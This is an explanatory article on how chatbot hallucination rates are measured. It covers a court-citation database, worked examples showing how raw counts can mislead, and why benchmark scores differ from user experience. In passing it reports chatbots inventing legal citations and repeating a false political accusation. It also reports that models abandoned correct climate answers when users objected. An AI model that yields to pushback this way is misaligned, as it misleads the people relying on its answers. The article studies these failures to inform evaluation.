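The highest rates by topic were 60% for mathematics and numbers, 60% for dates and calendars, and 42% for questions about AI models. These figures are rough because the 400 conversations were spread over 24 topics, an average of only about 17 each. Some users may also have been testing the models rather than seeking information; one of the examples is a version of a well-known riddle about the price of a bat and a ball.

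The models are now more than three years old, so these rates do not describe current ones. The study is mainly useful for its method, which researchers could apply to newer conversations. They would still need human graders, or better automated ones than the six open models Ren and colleagues tested. Of those six, the one that found the most hallucinations caught 72% of them, and only 54% of its flags were correct.

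### What a list of court cases can show

Some evidence comes from court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with material invented by AI, most often citations of cases that do not exist. In a well-known example from 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

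A list of court filings with citations invented by chatbots shows that these errors occur in real work, what forms they take and what consequences the people responsible face. It also gives a minimum number of cases. It can't show how often chatbots invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with chatbots and got right.

An invented citation enters the database only after a series of events. Someone uses a chatbot for a court filing, the chatbot invents a case, and nobody removes it before filing. The judge or the opposing side then has to notice, and the court has to mention it in a decision that reaches Charlotin. A change at any of these points changes the count. The following figures are invented to show how:

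| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with a chatbot | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 100 | 150 |
| Share that courts notice and record | 20% | 40% |
| Database entries | 20 | 60 |

If the error rate halves while use triples, total errors rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If courts also notice twice as large a share of those errors, the number of database entries triples. The chance of an invented citation in any one filing has halved, but a reader of the database might conclude that chatbots have become three times as error-prone.

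A lawyer deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know the rate at which filings prepared with one contain invented cases. The total number of invented cases matters to the courts, because each one takes time to deal with, and for them the situation has become worse. To estimate the rate, a researcher could check every citation in a random sample of filings, but would also need to know which filings people had prepared with a chatbot. Otherwise, the sample would give only the share of all filings with an invented case.

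The same arithmetic applies to news. The share of people surveyed worldwide who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Even if each user asked no more questions than before, the error rate would have to fall by 30% to keep the number of wrong answers level.

### Why test scores and experience can differ

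A falling hallucination rate on a test can be real and still make little difference to users, for several reasons.

A test may cover only the easier part of a subject. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes research by University College London for UNESCO in which models correctly answered about 90% of simple questions on climate science, but only 33.8% of questions about the combined effect of two climate policies. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili.

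Test makers also prefer questions with a single right answer, while the answer to many practical questions depends on who is asking. Which?, a British consumer organization, found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. The law requires it only for travellers who need a visa, and UK residents generally don't need one. Even a test about everyday needs may not use people's own questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has 22,000 questions about public services, but its makers generated them from UK government web pages.

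The same model can perform very differently depending on its evidence and settings. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles by professional fact-checkers. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 on judging claims, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. Ordinary web search rarely helps that much. A developer may also publish results for its highest reasoning setting when most people use a faster, free version.

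**False premises and disagreement.** Most tests ask a neutral question and stop after the answer. Real users may ask a question that contains a mistake, such as how to claim a benefit that no longer exists, or insist that a correct answer is wrong. In the climate study, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. Eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

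Models can also reject a true premise. When the Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters in the EBU study asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested the user might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

SimpleQA only includes questions whose answers stay the same over time, but many people want to know what is true today. In October 2026, NewsGuard tested chatbots on a false accusation against James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, based on a video probably altered with AI. According to UA.News, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews repeated the accusation. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, these tools referred users to the fact-checks. A test a few weeks later would have missed the error,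 although most people may ask in the first days.

Longer answers can be more likely to contain an error even when a smaller share of their claims is wrong. If the share of wrong claims falls from 2% to 1% while answers grow from 8 claims to 20, the share of answers with at least one error rises from about 15% to 18%, assuming the errors are independent. Longer answers can also look more trustworthy. Forum AI reported that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

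**Harder requests.** People who find a chatbot reliable may start to trust it with more difficult tasks. In this invented example, the error rate halves for both easy and hard requests, but the user's overall error rate rises:

| | Easy requests | Error rate | Hard requests | Error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 90% of total | 2% | 10% of total | 20% | 3.8% |
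| Later model | 60% of total | 1% | 40% of total | 10% | 4.6% |

The user still benefits in one sense, because the later model is better at every task. But someone who judges the model by how often they run into mistakes will see no improvement.

An error does more harm if nobody notices it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Reuters Institute's survey, as reported by The Decoder, gives a figure of 4%, but that is the share of all respondents, including people who do not use chatbots, who always or often click through. Journalists in the EBU study said that checking one response could take hours.

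The Open Data Institute warns that users tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, users may overlook signs of an error or trust the system's judgment over their own. If a group of users receives 100 wrong answers and catches half, it misses 50. If it later receives 150 and catches only a fifth, it misses 120, even though the error rate may have halved.

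### Evidence that answers have improved

The progress measured on tests may still be real. The BBC comparison is the best outside evidence of improvement, because journalists from the same organization applied similar criteria in both rounds. Significant problems fell overall, and the share of responses that confused opinion with fact dropped from 12% to 3%. The number of responses without a direct link to a source fell from 25 to one. The evidence for fewer factual errors is weaker, because the fall was small and limited to two of the four assistants.

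Later models have probably done better. ChatGPT's answers in the EBU study came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 in August 2025. In OpenAI's test on representative ChatGPT prompts, the fast version of GPT-5 made major errors in slightly more than half as many responses as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rate in that test was close to the EBU study's figure for ChatGPT, where journalists found problems with general accuracy in 20% of answers, although the two tests used different questions and standards.

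Chatbots also seem fairly good at resisting falsehoods that fact-checkers have already debunked. Full Fact's results support this, as does a test by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute. UA.News reports that the center tested leading chatbots on common conspiracy theories about vote-rigging, and the chatbots rejected them even when users kept insisting.
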